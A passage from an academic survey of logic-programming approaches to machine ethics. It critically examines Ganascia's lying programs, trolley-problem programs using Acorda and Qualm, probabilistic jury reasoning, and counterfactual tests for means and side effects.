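According to Ganascia, these lines require that an ideal society have at least one person who can be trusted. If the speaker adopts lying as a maxim, everybody does, and nobody can be trusted. The solver rejects that maxim, so the speaker tells the truth and gives the friend away.

The third of these lines contradicts that explanation because, as printed, it makes the world ideal when there is somebody one can't trust. The table compares the printed line with the same line without `not`.

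| Speaker's maxim | Who can be trusted | With `not trust(P)`, as printed | With `trust(P)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | everyone | no ideal world, maxim rejected | ideal world, maxim accepted |
| lie | no one | ideal world, maxim accepted | no ideal world, maxim rejected |

Run as printed, the program gives lying as the Kantian choice. The same error appears both times the conference paper prints the line. But Ganascia reports the result that the corrected line gives, which suggests that he ran a correct program and misprinted it.

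The corrected line also fits another example in the paper. Ganascia adds a rule by which one person, Peter, lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder. Nobody can then trust Peter, but people can still trust everyone else, so the world remains ideal. On this reading, Kant's test excludes only a general right to lie, so it leaves room for people who lie.

In this program the speaker tells the truth whatever the consequences, even murder, as Kant would wish. But the program reaches this result partly because it can express so few maxims. The speaker can adopt "tell the truth when asked" or "lie when asked", but not "lie to murderers about their victims", because the program does not represent the person addressed. If everyone adopted that narrower maxim, friends could still trust each other, even though murderers could trust nobody. An old objection to Kant's test is that its verdict depends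 on how one describes the maxim, and here the programmer has chosen the description. Ganascia defends the choice as an interpretation, arguing that speech is a public act for Kant but a communication between particular people for Constant. The program also leaves out Kant's argument, specific to the dispute with Constant, that liars must answer for the harm their lies do.

### The program after Constant

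For Constant, Ganascia adds the listener to each statement and brings back the notions of worse and worst consequences. In shortened form:

```
act(tell(Q, truth)) ← not undeserving(Q).
act(tell(Q, lie))   ← undeserving(Q).
undeserving(Q) ← worst(tell(Q, truth), C), worse(C, tell(Q, lie)).
```

The first line is the general duty to tell the truth, and the second covers people who don't deserve it. Without `not`, the two principles would contradict each other, as Ganascia acknowledges in *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents*, because a general duty to tell the truth applies to murderers too. His interest in the problem was partly practical. He describes software assistants that managed people's diaries. One rang its owner at 3 a.m. to report that his ten o'clock flight would be late, and another couldn't handle the case where its owner was in the office but wanted to see nobody.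 A discreet assistant would sometimes have to withhold the truth, and he hoped that defaults with exceptions would help in designing one.

In the murderer's case, every answer set contains the lie. Ganascia points out that this happens even though the program includes no preference for lying over denouncing someone. If so, the program based on Constant would have an advantage over the Aristotelian one, which did not settle the case until he added that preference.

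The claim is literally correct, but the trace shows that the preference is now built into the new program's exception. The values are the same as before, so lying and murder are still each worse than the other by default. The Aristotelian program used both comparisons, one to call an answer just and the other to call it unjust, and ended in a tie. The exception uses only one. It labels the questioner undeserving because the murder is worse than the lie, without checking whether the lie is also worse than the murder. If the programmer had instead written that a listener deserves the truth whenever lying is worse than what the truth would bring about, the speaker would have told the truth under the same values.

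A few changes to the values confirm this:

| Change | Does the exception apply? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | lie |
| add `better(lie, murder)` | yes | lie |
| add `better(murder, lie)` | no | truth |
| replace the murder with embarrassment, also bad by default | yes | lie |

Adding the preference that decided the Aristotelian case makes no difference here, because the exception already assumes it. In the last row, the truth would only embarrass somebody, but nothing in the program yields `better(embarrassment, lie)`, so embarrassment counts as worse than lying and the speaker lies. To make the speaker honest about embarrassing matters, the programmer would have to add that preference, along with one for every other minor harm that doesn't justify a lie. The program therefore still needs stated preferences, but now for the cases in which the speaker should tell the truth.

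The third rule also applies regardless of what kind of person is asking. Suppose an innocent neighbour asks where the friend is and would unwittingly repeat the answer to the murderer. Telling the neighbour the truth would lead to the same murder, so under the rule the neighbour doesn't deserve it. Constant's murderer, by contrast, lost the right to the truth because of what he intended to do.

### The 2015 revision

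In a chapter for *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (Trappl 2015), Ganascia returned to the lying case but developed only the first program. He now presented it as consequentialist rather than Aristotelian, and summed it up in the rule that the best action is the one whose worst consequences are the least bad. He introduced the problem with a short story by John McCarthy, in which the rules for household robots forbid them to simulate love. When a mother rejects her baby, her robot has to break that rule or let the child die.

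The chapter inserts a step before the labels `just` and `unjust`. An action is good if its worst consequence compares well with some consequence of an alternative, and evil if it compares badly. An action that is both is a dilemma, and only then can the solver choose between `just` and `unjust`. The chapter also redefines `worse`:

```
worse(A, B) ← better_or_equal(B, A), not better_or_equal(A, B).
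```

In this program, anything is at least as good as a lie, and anything is at least as good as a murder. A lie and a murder are therefore each at least as good as the other, so they tie. The 2007 program instead had two comparisons that contradicted each other.

The new program has four answer sets, and the speaker lies in two of them. The truth leads to a murder if either the speaker or a second person, Paul, tells it, so each of them can lie or tell the truth. Nobody dies if Peter tells the truth, so he always does. To settle the speaker's case, Ganascia again adds a preference by hand, this time that murder is worse than the speaker's lie. The speaker lies in both remaining answer sets, but the preference doesn't cover Paul's lie, so Paul still gives the friend away in one of them.

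The new definition also changes the outcome of the 2007 program based on Constant. With it, murder is no longer worse than lying, so the exception doesn't apply and the speaker tells the murderer the truth. The speaker lies only if someone adds the preference that Ganascia had said the program didn't need. The earlier result depended on the peculiar default that made lying and murder each worse than the other.

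The chapter also gives a second version of the method for a BDI agent, a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent's beliefs include its values and its knowledge of consequences. If its only value is that lying is worse than telling the truth, it tells the truth, even though it knows that somebody will be murdered. If the programmer adds that murder is bad, the agent can't choose between lying and telling the truth. It lies only if the programmer instead states that murder is worse than lying. Ganascia says in Trappl's volume that this version could easily be adapted to egoism or altruism, but less easily to Kant's ethics.

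Ganascia describes the rule about worst consequences as a case of utilitarian ethics, but a utilitarian would add up the good and bad effects. He mentions such a sum only as a possible modification. The method doesn't account for numbers or probabilities. If the programmer lists murder as a consequence of two answers, their worst consequences are the same, even if one answer will certainly lead to a murder and the other has only a small chance of doing so.

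### Two lies in Sartre's *The Wall*

In later work, Ganascia and his colleagues at the Sorbonne examine Kant's warning about lies that go wrong. They use Jean-Paul Sartre's 1939 story *The Wall*, in which Falangists in the Spanish Civil War question a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about his comrade Ramon Gris. In their simplified version, Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. Under further pressure, he says that Ramon is in the cemetery, which he also believes to be false. Ramon happens to be there, and the Falangists kill him.

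Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia outlined a program for judging the two lies in *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, a set of slides from March 2025, and a paper of October 2026 gave a fuller version. The program represents Pablo's beliefs and the real situation separately. A statement is honest if it agrees with his beliefs and true if it agrees with the real situation, so the cemetery answer is both a lie and true. The program then applies the same causal rules to his beliefs, to work out the consequences he expects from each answer, and to the real situation, to work out the actual consequences.

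The program applies five moral rules. The Kantian rule forbids lying and also forbids enabling a killing. Two rules are based on Constant; one permits a lie if the listener doesn't deserve the truth, and the other permits it if honesty would lead to something worse. The last two rules permit only the options with the highest utility, one using the utility Pablo expects and the other the utility that actually results. Each cell in the table gives the verdict on the Madrid lie and then on the cemetery lie.

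| Rule | March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian | forbidden, forbidden | forbidden, forbidden |
| Constant, truth not deserved | permitted, permitted | permitted, permitted |
| Constant, honesty would be worse | permitted, forbidden | permitted, permitted |
| Expected utility | permitted, forbidden | permitted, forbidden |
| Actual utility | forbidden, forbidden | permitted, forbidden |

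The story stayed the same, but two of the ten verdicts changed with the encoding. In 2025 the rule for actual utility added up the consequences of both lies. The 2026 program calculates the utility of each complete decision separately, so Ramon's death no longer counts against the Madrid answer. Expected utility forbids the cemetery lie in both versions, but for different reasons. In their slides, Icard and colleagues cite Ramon's death, which Pablo did not foresee. In the 2026 program, Pablo rejects the cemetery because he expects the Falangists to find nobody there and punish him, whereas he could escape while they searched Madrid.

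The utilities in the 2026 paper are −4 for a killing and −3 for any other harm. Given Pablo's beliefs, the honest answer scores −4, the cemetery lie −3, and the Madrid lie followed by an escape 0. The second rule based on Constant excuses the cemetery lie because −3 is better than −4. If the programmer had rated a beating at −5, the same rule would have forbidden the lie. Icard and colleagues give no source for these numbers, and where such values should come from is a general problem for programs of this kind.

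Icard and colleagues consider the program validated because it classifies the two lies as they intended and its verdicts agree with established analyses of lying. This agreement shows that a programmer can encode a moral judgement and have a solver compute its consequences. It is little evidence that the rules are right, since they knew the verdicts they wanted when they wrote the rules. The same is true of the programs for Kant and Constant, whose answers to the murderer have been famous for two centuries. The 2007 conference paper, the 2015 chapter and the work on *The Wall* do not test their rules on cases chosen by somebody else or compare the results with people's judgements. Ganascia (2007) stated more modest aims in *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, the journal version of the first paper. He wanted to clarify the assumptions of ethical theories and to have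 a solver derive their consequences so that one could compare them rigorously. The programs do serve that purpose, since one can trace the hidden preference in the program after Constant only because Ganascia wrote the rules out in full.

The paper on *The Wall* varies its case twice, changing a few facts but keeping the rules the same. In one variant, the questioner is a good friend of Pablo's who isn't a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. The first rule based on Constant now forbids the lie, because the friend has not forfeited the right to the truth, while the second still permits it, because the truth would get Ramon killed. The rules thus separate whether someone deserves the truth from what the truth would lead to. The 2007 program had merged these ideas by calling people undeserving merely because of what the truth would lead to, so its speaker would lie to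 the friend.

The other variant is less informative. It makes the Madrid story believable to the Falangists, so they go there and Pablo can get away. Icard and colleagues say that expected utility now favours Madrid over the cemetery. But expected utility depends only on Pablo's beliefs, and he thought the Madrid story believable from the start. The program already preferred Madrid in the original case, so the added fact can change only what actually happens to him.

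### Honest statements that turn out to be false

Pablo's beliefs stay fixed while the program evaluates him, but a speaker may learn something after speaking. *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) extended the program to statements that a speaker believed at the time and later finds to be false. In the paper's example, a client asks a legal assistant how long she has to appeal against a decision. The assistant relies on an outdated rule and says 30 days, but later finds out that the correct answer is 15. The example raises the question of whether the assistant must correct itself.

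The rule against lying can't require speakers to correct their honest mistakes. In the program, a statement's honesty depends on what the speaker believed when making it, so an honest mistake never becomes a lie. Icard and colleagues prove that, in their model, a speaker who has been honest so far never violates the rule by leaving a mistake uncorrected. They therefore add a second maxim, which forbids a speaker to let others go on believing something the speaker told them but no longer believes. The need for this maxim is easy to miss in an informal account of honesty, but writing out the rules can reveal it.

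The programmer supplies one set of beliefs for when the assistant first answers and another for after the discovery, so the program doesn't work out how the beliefs change. A correction becomes available when the assistant no longer believes what it said but thinks the client would still believe it. While there is time to appeal, the new maxim and both utility rules require the correction, because otherwise the client will miss the deadline. If the 15 days have passed, a correction can't prevent any harm, so the utility rules permit the assistant to say nothing, but the new maxim still requires it to tell the client.

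## Abduction in moral judgement: the programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya

Ganascia wrote a separate program for each moral theory, so his Kantian program ignored consequences and his Aristotelian one contained no absolute prohibition. Many people's judgements seem to combine concern for consequences with prohibitions. They accept that one may cause a death to prevent five, but think that some ways of doing so are wrong. Pereira and Saptawijaya tried to reproduce such judgements in a single program. They tested it on the trolley problem, a family of imagined cases that began with a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In each case a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody intervenes in a way that kills one.

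In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009), Pereira and Saptawijaya used Acorda, a system that works out the consequences of each of an agent's options and then chooses among those consequences. Acorda runs on Prolog and computes answer sets with smodels, the solver Ganascia also used.

### Prohibit first, then compare

In the trolley programs, the abducibles are the things a person could do, such as throwing a switch or merely watching. The logic program states what each would lead to. Two integrity constraints then restrict the solutions:

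```
falsum <- not observed_end.
falsum <- intentional_killing.
```

In Acorda, `falsum` stands for a contradiction. The first constraint discards any solution that doesn't lead to some ending, good or bad, and the second discards any that involves an intentional killing.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's first constraint requires only that the case have an ending, so watching is always available. If the goal were to save the five, watching would not be a solution, just as doing nothing was not a solution when Ann had to get her neighbour to the clinic. A case in which the only rescue is wrong would then have no solution.

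A preference then compares the remaining solutions by the number of deaths. In simplified notation, it reads:

```
eliminate(watching) <- deaths(watching, N), deaths(rescue, K), K < N.
eliminate(rescue)   <- deaths(watching, N), deaths(rescue, K), K >= N.
```

The first line eliminates watching, which lets N people die, if some permitted rescue kills fewer than N. The second eliminates any rescue that kills N or more, so in a tie the program recommends watching.

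This order lets one program hold both a prohibition and a comparison of outcomes. Suppose the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. If the comparison came first, it would discard watching, because five deaths are worse than one. The constraint would then discard the push, and no option would remain. With the constraint first, only the push is discarded, and watching remains. The prohibition is also absolute. If the trolley threatened a million people, the constraint would still discard the push, because it applies regardless of the number of deaths. A programmer who thinks that a great enough disaster would justify the push needs a different constraint.

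In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira connect the two stages with the dual-process model in psychology. On this model, quick emotional reactions lead people to reject harm as a means, and slower deliberation leads them to favour the greatest welfare. Saptawijaya and Pereira liken the constraint to the reaction and the preference to the deliberation, because the program can apply the preference only after computing each option's consequences. But the program can't apply the constraint immediately either, because it has to derive an ending before it can derive `intentional_killing`. The comparison with emotion is also loose by their own account, since their *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming* counts the role of emotions among the things that logic programming can't yet model directly.

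### The bystander and the footbridge

The prohibition comes from the doctrine of double effect. In the version Pereira and Saptawijaya take from the psychologist Marc Hauser, one may harm a person as a foreseen consequence of an act that leads to a greater good, but not as an intended means to that good.

In the bystander case, Hank can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill a man called John. Slightly shortened and rearranged, the program is:

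```
side_track.   on_side(john).   human(john).

expect(watching).
expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track.

end(die(5)) <- consider(watching).
turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch).
kill(1) <- turn_side, human(X), on_side(X).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- kill(N), turn_side.
```

`expect` marks an action as available, and `consider` holds in the solutions that assume it. Further lines make watching and throwing the switch mutually exclusive. The label `ni_kill` stands for a killing that is not intentional, and `i_kill` for one that is. For the doctrine of double effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya define:

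```
intentional_killing <- end(save_men, i_kill(N)).
```

If Hank watches, the program derives `end(die(5))`. If he throws the switch, it derives `turn_side`, then `kill(1)`, then `end(save_men, ni_kill(1))`. Neither ending contains `i_kill`, so both solutions satisfy the constraints. The preference eliminates watching because it leads to five deaths rather than one, so Hank throws the switch.

In the footbridge case, Ian stands on a bridge over the track beside John, who is heavy enough to stop the trolley. The rules for watching stay the same, and these replace the rest:

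```
expect(shove(X)) <- stand_near(X).
on_track(X) <- consider(shove(X)).
kill(1) <- on_track(X), human(X).
kill(0) <- on_track(X), inanimate_object(X).
stop_train(X) <- heavy(X), on_track(X).
end(save_men, i_kill(N))  <- kill(N), stop_train(X), human(X).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- kill(N), stop_train(X), inanimate_object(X).
```

Shoving John puts him on the track, where he stops the trolley and dies. Since John is human, the program derives `end(save_men, i_kill(1))` and from it `intentional_killing`, which violates the constraint. Watching is the only solution left, so Ian lets the five die.

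Pereira and Saptawijaya then added a heavy rock to see whether the rules would still work. If both John and the rock are within reach, Ian can shove the rock. If he does, nobody dies, the label is `ni_kill(0)`, and the preference selects shoving it over watching.

In another variant, either John or the rock is within reach, and a pair of rules like those for Ann's two appointments generates both possibilities. Three solutions now satisfy the constraints: Ian watches with John beside him, watches with the rock beside him, or shoves the rock. The preference that worked before would eliminate both solutions in which he watches, because each costs five lives and shoving the rock costs none. But if only John is there, Ian has no rock to shove. The solutions now differ in what the situation is as well as in what Ian does, and it makes sense to compare actions only within the same situation. Pereira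 and Saptawijaya replaced the preference for this variant with a single line, again simplified here:

```
eliminate(watching) <- stand_near(rock).
```

This line eliminates the solution in which Ian lets people die although a rock is at hand. The result is right, but the line refers specifically to the rock, so it would have to change if the object were a suitcase.

### The loop and the doctrine of triple effect

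In the loop case, the side track curves back to the main track and would bring the trolley round to the five people. A heavy man is standing on the loop. If Ned throws the switch, the trolley hits the man and slows down, which gives the five time to escape. Diverting the trolley would not save them if the man were not there, so his body is a means of saving them, and the doctrine of double effect forbids Ned to throw the switch. Yet Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the philosopher Michael Otsuka's observation that most moral philosophers consider throwing the switch permissible.

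Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect offers a defence of Ned. It distinguishes doing something in order to bring about an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. In Kamm's example, someone gives a party for fun, and only because she knows her guests will help her clean up, but she does not give it in order to make them clean. Similarly, Ned diverts the trolley to get it away from the five. This creates a new problem, since the trolley will come back, but the collision with the man will remove that problem. On Kamm's view, Ned acts because the trolley will hit the man, but need not act in order to make it hit him. She would still condemn Ian, who shoves John in order to make the trolley hit him.

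To show the difference in code, Pereira and Saptawijaya compare the loop with a case in which the side track is empty and Ned can shove a man onto it after throwing the switch. The main rules are:

```
expect(shoving) <- consider(throwing_switch), empty_sidetrack.
place_man_sidetrack <- consider(shoving).

end(save_men, standing_hitting) <- turn_side, man_stand_sidetrack.
end(save_men, placing_hitting)  <- turn_side, place_man_sidetrack.

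intentional_killing <- end(save_men, placing_hitting).
```

If a man is already standing on the loop, throwing the switch leads to `standing_hitting`, which isn't an intentional killing on this definition, so Ned may throw it. If the loop is empty, he can save the five only by also shoving a man onto it. That leads to `placing_hitting`, and the constraint discards the solution.

| Case | Double effect | Triple effect |
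|---|---|---|
| Bystander | permissible | permissible |
| Footbridge | impermissible | impermissible |
| Loop, man already on the track | impermissible | permissible |
| Loop, man shoved onto the track | impermissible | impermissible |

Acorda can also inspect a solution, checking whether a statement holds in it without making further assumptions. In the original loop, inspection shows that the man is an obstacle when throwing the switch is the only assumption. In the other case, the program must also assume `shoving` before there is an obstacle. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat this difference as the computational counterpart of Kamm's distinction.

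However, the program tests whether Ned put the man on the track, whereas Kamm's doctrine concerns Ned's reason for acting. If Ned hated the man and threw the switch to have him hit, Kamm's doctrine would count against him. The program would still permit the act, because it contains nothing about Ned's aims beyond his choice of action.

### The program's verdicts and people's judgements

Three more cases complete the set of six. In the man-in-front case, a heavy object on the side track stops the trolley, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. In the drop-man case, a switch drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path. In the collapse-bridge case, a switch brings down the footbridge, which stops the trolley and kills a man standing on the bridge.

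Pereira and Saptawijaya count a verdict as appropriate if it agrees with what most people judge. They take people's judgements from John Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007), which studies moral judgement using concepts from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. They summarise the judgements only as permissible or impermissible. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which Mikhail co-authored, gives percentages for four closely matching cases.

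| Case | Acorda, double effect | Summary from Mikhail | Share calling it permissible (Hauser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | permissible | permissible | 89% |
| Footbridge | impermissible | impermissible | 11% |
| Loop | impermissible | impermissible | 56% |
| Man in front | permissible | permissible | 72% |
| Drop man | impermissible | impermissible | not reported |
| Collapse bridge | permissible | permissible | not reported |

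Acorda agrees with the summary in all six cases, but the summary doesn't match the percentages in the loop case. Between September 2003 and January 2004, Hauser and colleagues collected answers from about 5,000 visitors to a website, from 120 countries with a strong bias towards English-speaking ones. In their version of the bystander case, the person who diverts the train is a passenger on it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who allowed the action in the loop case runs from 53 to 59 per cent, so a majority of this sample clearly allowed what the program forbids. By Pereira and Saptawijaya's own standard of appropriateness, the triple-effect verdict fits these data better.

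The same experiment does give the doctrine of double effect some support. The loop and man-in-front cases differ only in whether the man is a means or a side effect, and the share of respondents who allowed the act was 16 percentage points lower when he was a means. The gap between the first two cases is much larger, but those cases also differ in that Ian touches his victim and creates a new threat, whereas the passenger only redirects an existing one. Whether a harm is a means or a side effect therefore seems to influence people's judgements, though far less than the footbridge case alone would suggest. An integrity constraint can't represent an influence of that size, because it either rules out a solution or allows it.

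There are no human judgements to compare with the results for Pereira and Saptawijaya's other variants. The table shows which solutions satisfy the constraints in each variant and which remain after applying the preference.

| Variant | Satisfy the constraints | Remain after the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, man and rock both in reach | watch; shove rock | shove rock |
| Footbridge, man or rock in reach | watch (man); watch (rock); shove rock | watch (man); shove rock |
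| Two loops, man on one and rock on the other | watch; divert towards rock | divert towards rock |
| One loop, with man or rock on it | watch (man); watch (rock); divert towards rock | watch (man); divert towards rock |
| One loop, man on it or track empty (triple effect) | watch or divert, in either situation | watch if empty; divert if the man is there |

### Do the verdicts follow from the principle?

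Some of the verdicts depend on the facts, as one would hope. From the footbridge case onwards, all the double-effect programs label a killing as intentional when the thing that stops the trolley is human. A man stops the trolley in the drop-man case and a bridge stops it in the collapse-bridge case, so the programs reach opposite verdicts without anyone having to enter them separately.

The bystander program has no such test. Its only rule for the switch attaches `ni_kill` to the result directly. The loop program has the test, but it has no fact stating that the track loops. Suppose we apply its rules to an ordinary side track that leads away from the five, with a heavy man standing on it. He slows the trolley when it hits him, and he is human, so the program labels his death intentional and forbids diverting the trolley. But the five would have been safe without him, so his death is a side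 effect, as in the bystander case. Conversely, the bystander rules would permit Ned to divert the trolley onto the loop. To choose the right rules for each case, the programmer must already know whether the rescue depends on the man's body, which is what one must determine to apply the doctrine of double effect.

The definitions of the two doctrines aren't interchangeable either. The triple-effect definition tests for the label `placing_hitting`, which the footbridge program never produces. If one inserts that definition into the footbridge program, nothing forbids Ian from shoving John, although Kamm's doctrine forbids it. Likewise, the double-effect definition would permit Ned to shove a man onto the track in the last loop program, because no rule there produces `i_kill`. A small misprint in the variant with one loop and either a man or a rock on it shows the same dependence on labels.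 The printed rules use `save(5)` but the prohibition tests for `save_men`, so the prohibition wouldn't apply if the program were run exactly as printed. The reported results are those that consistent names would give.

In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that they modelled each case individually and that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules of the case. They describe the examples, taken ready-made from the literature, as a proof of possibility. The programs do prove that a solver can combine a prohibition with a comparison of outcomes and apply both consistently. But the programs provide little evidence that the rules would handle a new case, because Pereira and Saptawijaya described the few cases themselves and knew which verdicts they wanted. A stronger test would fix the rules first and then let other people describe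 the cases. It would also require rules that derive from the causal facts whether a harm is a means, which Pereira and Saptawijaya later attempted with counterfactuals.

### Uncertain outcomes and unseen acts

The trolley programs assume that everyone knows exactly what will happen. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira dropped this assumption in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2012). Their system, later called Probabilistic EPA, combines an abductive system similar to Acorda with P-log, a form of answer set programming that can calculate probabilities.

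In Pereira and Saptawijaya's version of the bystander case, the five people on the track may help each other escape. Each gets help with probability 0.6. A person without help dies, and a person with help still dies with probability 0.4. Each person's chance of dying is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the chance that all five die is 0.64 to the fifth power, or 0.107. The program multiplies this by five, compares the result, about 0.54, with the one death on the side track, and selects watching. If the risk to a person with help rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance that all five die rises to 0.254, the product exceeds 1, and the program selects throwing the switch.

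Han and colleagues rightly conclude that a moral decision should take the level of uncertainty into account, but the calculation leaves out every outcome in which one to four people die. In the first setting, watching leads to 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 expected deaths, far worse than one. Even if help always saved a person's life, two of the five would be expected to die. Someone who wanted to minimise expected deaths would therefore throw the switch in both settings.

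Their uncertain footbridge case uses expected utility instead. Ian can shove a man off the bridge, hoping the man will survive the fall and turn the trolley, but the man may later take revenge. The program gives revenge a utility of −10 and the deaths of the five −5. It has no constraint against intentional killing, so its recommendation depends on the numbers the programmer assigns. When the man is certain to survive near the switch and the five are otherwise certain to die, the program recommends shoving him if the probability of revenge is 0.2. If the probability is 0.6, it recommends watching, because an expected loss of 6 is worse than a loss of 5. Han and colleagues read this as a decision maker putting his own safety before other factors.

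In the main example, a jury must decide whether Ian intentionally shoved a man who died on the track. A witness saw Ian on the bridge, but nobody saw him shove the man. The abducibles are now the two verdicts, guilty beyond reasonable doubt and not guilty. The program makes a guilty verdict available if the probability of an intentional shove is above 0.95, and a verdict of not guilty if it is below 0.6. Between these thresholds it gives no verdict, which Han and colleagues interpret as a need for more evidence.

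An accident would be more likely if Ian was running in a hurry or if the bridge was slippery. Each of these conditions has a prior probability of 0.4. Han and colleagues set the probability of an intentional shove at 0.97 if neither is true, 0.55 if only the first is true, 0.45 if only the second is true, and 0.05 if both are true. When the jurors know about one condition but not the other, the program averages over the unknown one, weighted by its prior probability. If they know only that the bridge was slippery, for example, the probability of an intentional shove is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.29.

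| What the jurors know | Probability of an intentional shove | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ian was running and the bridge was slippery | 0.05 | not guilty |
| The bridge was slippery | 0.29 | not guilty |
| Nothing about either fact | 0.597 | not guilty |
| The bridge was not slippery | 0.80 | none |
| Ian was not running and the bridge was not slippery | 0.97 | guilty |

The third row follows from the stated probabilities, although Han and colleagues don't discuss it. For the fourth they print 0.79, which doesn't change the verdict. From the third row down, the table shows non-monotonic reasoning. Learning that the bridge was dry removes the verdict of not guilty, and learning that Ian wasn't running produces a conviction.

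That conviction depends on the assumption that Ian shoved the man, which nobody saw and a defence lawyer would dispute. The program can represent the shove only as intentional or unintentional, so it leaves out the possibility that the man jumped or slipped without Ian touching him. Once the evidence rules out the two innocent explanations that the programmers listed, a guilty verdict follows almost automatically.

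A numerical threshold is also a doubtful account of proof. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* discusses an example by the legal scholar Charles Nesson. Twenty-four of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other hides in a shed, and no evidence shows which prisoner hid. Each prisoner has a 96 per cent probability of being guilty, yet people are reluctant to let a jury convict any of them on that basis. A threshold of 0.95 would convict all 25, even though one of them is certainly innocent. Lewis Ross (2024) calls the question of whether proof is simply a matter of probability the Proof Paradox. Han and colleagues say they don't mean to capture the full complexity of a court, but the paradox arises even in very simple cases.

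### Changing the moral rules in Qualm

An agent may have to adopt a new moral rule as well as update its facts when it gets new evidence. Qualm, a later system by Saptawijaya and Pereira, handles this by combining abduction with updates to the program. It can also answer counterfactual questions.

Qualm's abductive part, Tabdual, stores the solutions it finds in a table for reuse. If a later query comes with its own assumptions, which Saptawijaya and Pereira call an abductive context, Tabdual reuses a stored solution only if it is consistent with them. The update part, Evolp/R, changes which facts hold. In Qualm, every rule has a name and applies only while that name is switched on, so an update can switch a moral rule on or off without rewriting the program.

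The worked example is a story in which a robot must rescue a princess from a castle with two guards, a giant spider and a human ninja. Saptawijaya and Pereira give the robot these rules, here with shorter names:

```
guard(spider).   guard(ninja).   human(ninja).
value(spider, 0.4).   value(ninja, 0.7).
survive(G) ← value(G, V), V > 0.6.

save ← guard(G), fight(G), survive(G).     (utilitarian)
save ← guard(G), fight(G).                 (knight)
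```

Fighting a guard is the abducible. Under the first rule for `save`, the robot fights a guard only if it expects to survive the fight. Under the second, it tries to save the princess regardless of the risk.

The princess has a rule of her own, which Saptawijaya and Pereira name after Gandhi: the robot must not kill the human guard. She imposes it by sending the query with the assumption `not fight(ninja)`. The story then goes through four plots:

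| Rules switched on | Imposed assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | no attempt to save her |
| utilitarian | none | the robot fights the ninja and survives |
| utilitarian | don't fight the ninja | no solution, and the robot gives up |
| utilitarian and knight | don't fight the ninja | the robot fights the spider and dies |

In the second plot, Tabdual stores `fight(ninja)` as the solution. In the third, this clashes with the princess's assumption, so Tabdual can't reuse it. Fighting the spider doesn't satisfy the utilitarian rule, because its value of 0.4 is below the required 0.6. In the last plot, the princess insists that the robot save her and switches on the knight rule. This rule has no survival requirement, so `fight(spider)` becomes a solution.

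When both rules are on, the utilitarian rule makes no difference, because any fight that satisfies it also satisfies the knight rule. If the princess then withdrew her objection to killing the ninja, the robot could choose to fight either guard, with no preference for the one it could survive. Real rescuers who accept a risk usually still care how large it is. To keep that concern, the programmer would have to add a preference for survival that still applies under the knight rule.

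The names of the rules also promise more than the code contains. The "utilitarian" rule counts only the robot's survival and gives no weight to the ninja's life. The Gandhi rule has a different defect:

```
follow_gandhi ← guard(G), human(G), not fight(G).
```

`follow_gandhi` holds if there is at least one human guard whom the robot doesn't fight. This protects the ninja when there is only one, but if there were two, the robot could kill one and spare the other, and `follow_gandhi` would still hold. The constraint `← human(G), fight(G)` would protect both.

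Saptawijaya and Pereira interpret the exchange between the robot and the princess in terms of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that people justify their actions by principles that others could not reasonably reject. The robot can cite the rule it followed, and the princess can answer with an exception. But her exception takes effect because she has the power to impose it. The program never checks whether the robot, which dies under the knight rule, could reasonably have rejected her exception.

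## Causes, means and side effects: judging harm by counterfactuals

Two air raids kill the same number of civilians, and each ends a war. In the first, the pilots bomb civilians to terrorise the enemy into surrendering. In the second, they bomb a military target whose loss ends the war, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. The doctrine of double effect condemns the first raid and can permit the second. A program that evaluates only outcomes can't distinguish between the raids, because their outcomes are the same.

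Lists of outcomes also make it hard to tell who caused what. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) describe a case in which a hitman shoots one of the people on the trolley track before the trolley changes course. A program that compares the world before and after, and attributes every change to the person at the switch, also attributes the hitman's killing to that person. Other programs list the death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, so they treat pulling a lever like shooting someone. To avoid both mistakes, a program needs rules for how an action leads to a harm step by step.

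### Removing the harm and recomputing

In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya ask, for each raid, whether the war would have ended if no civilians had died. They treat the killing as a side effect if the war would still have ended, and as a means if it would not. Their procedure follows one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but without using probabilities. Qualm uses this procedure to answer counterfactual questions, with its abductive part handling the first step and its updating part the second.

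With longer names than in the original, the program for the terror raid is:

```
war_ends ← terror.
terror ← civilians_killed.
civilians_killed ← civilian_target_hit.
civilian_target_hit ← terror_bombing.
```

The program for the tactical raid is:

```
war_ends ← military_target_hit.
military_target_hit ← tactical_bombing.
civilians_killed ← tactical_bombing.
```

The first step is to abduce the background. Civilians died and the war ended, and in each program the only available explanation is that the raid took place, so the procedure adds the raid as a fact. The second step intervenes on the supposed cause. It adds a condition to every rule that could produce the deaths, and then switches those rules off. In the terror program this gives:

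```
civilians_killed ← civilian_target_hit, not make_not(civilians_killed).
make_not(civilians_killed).
```

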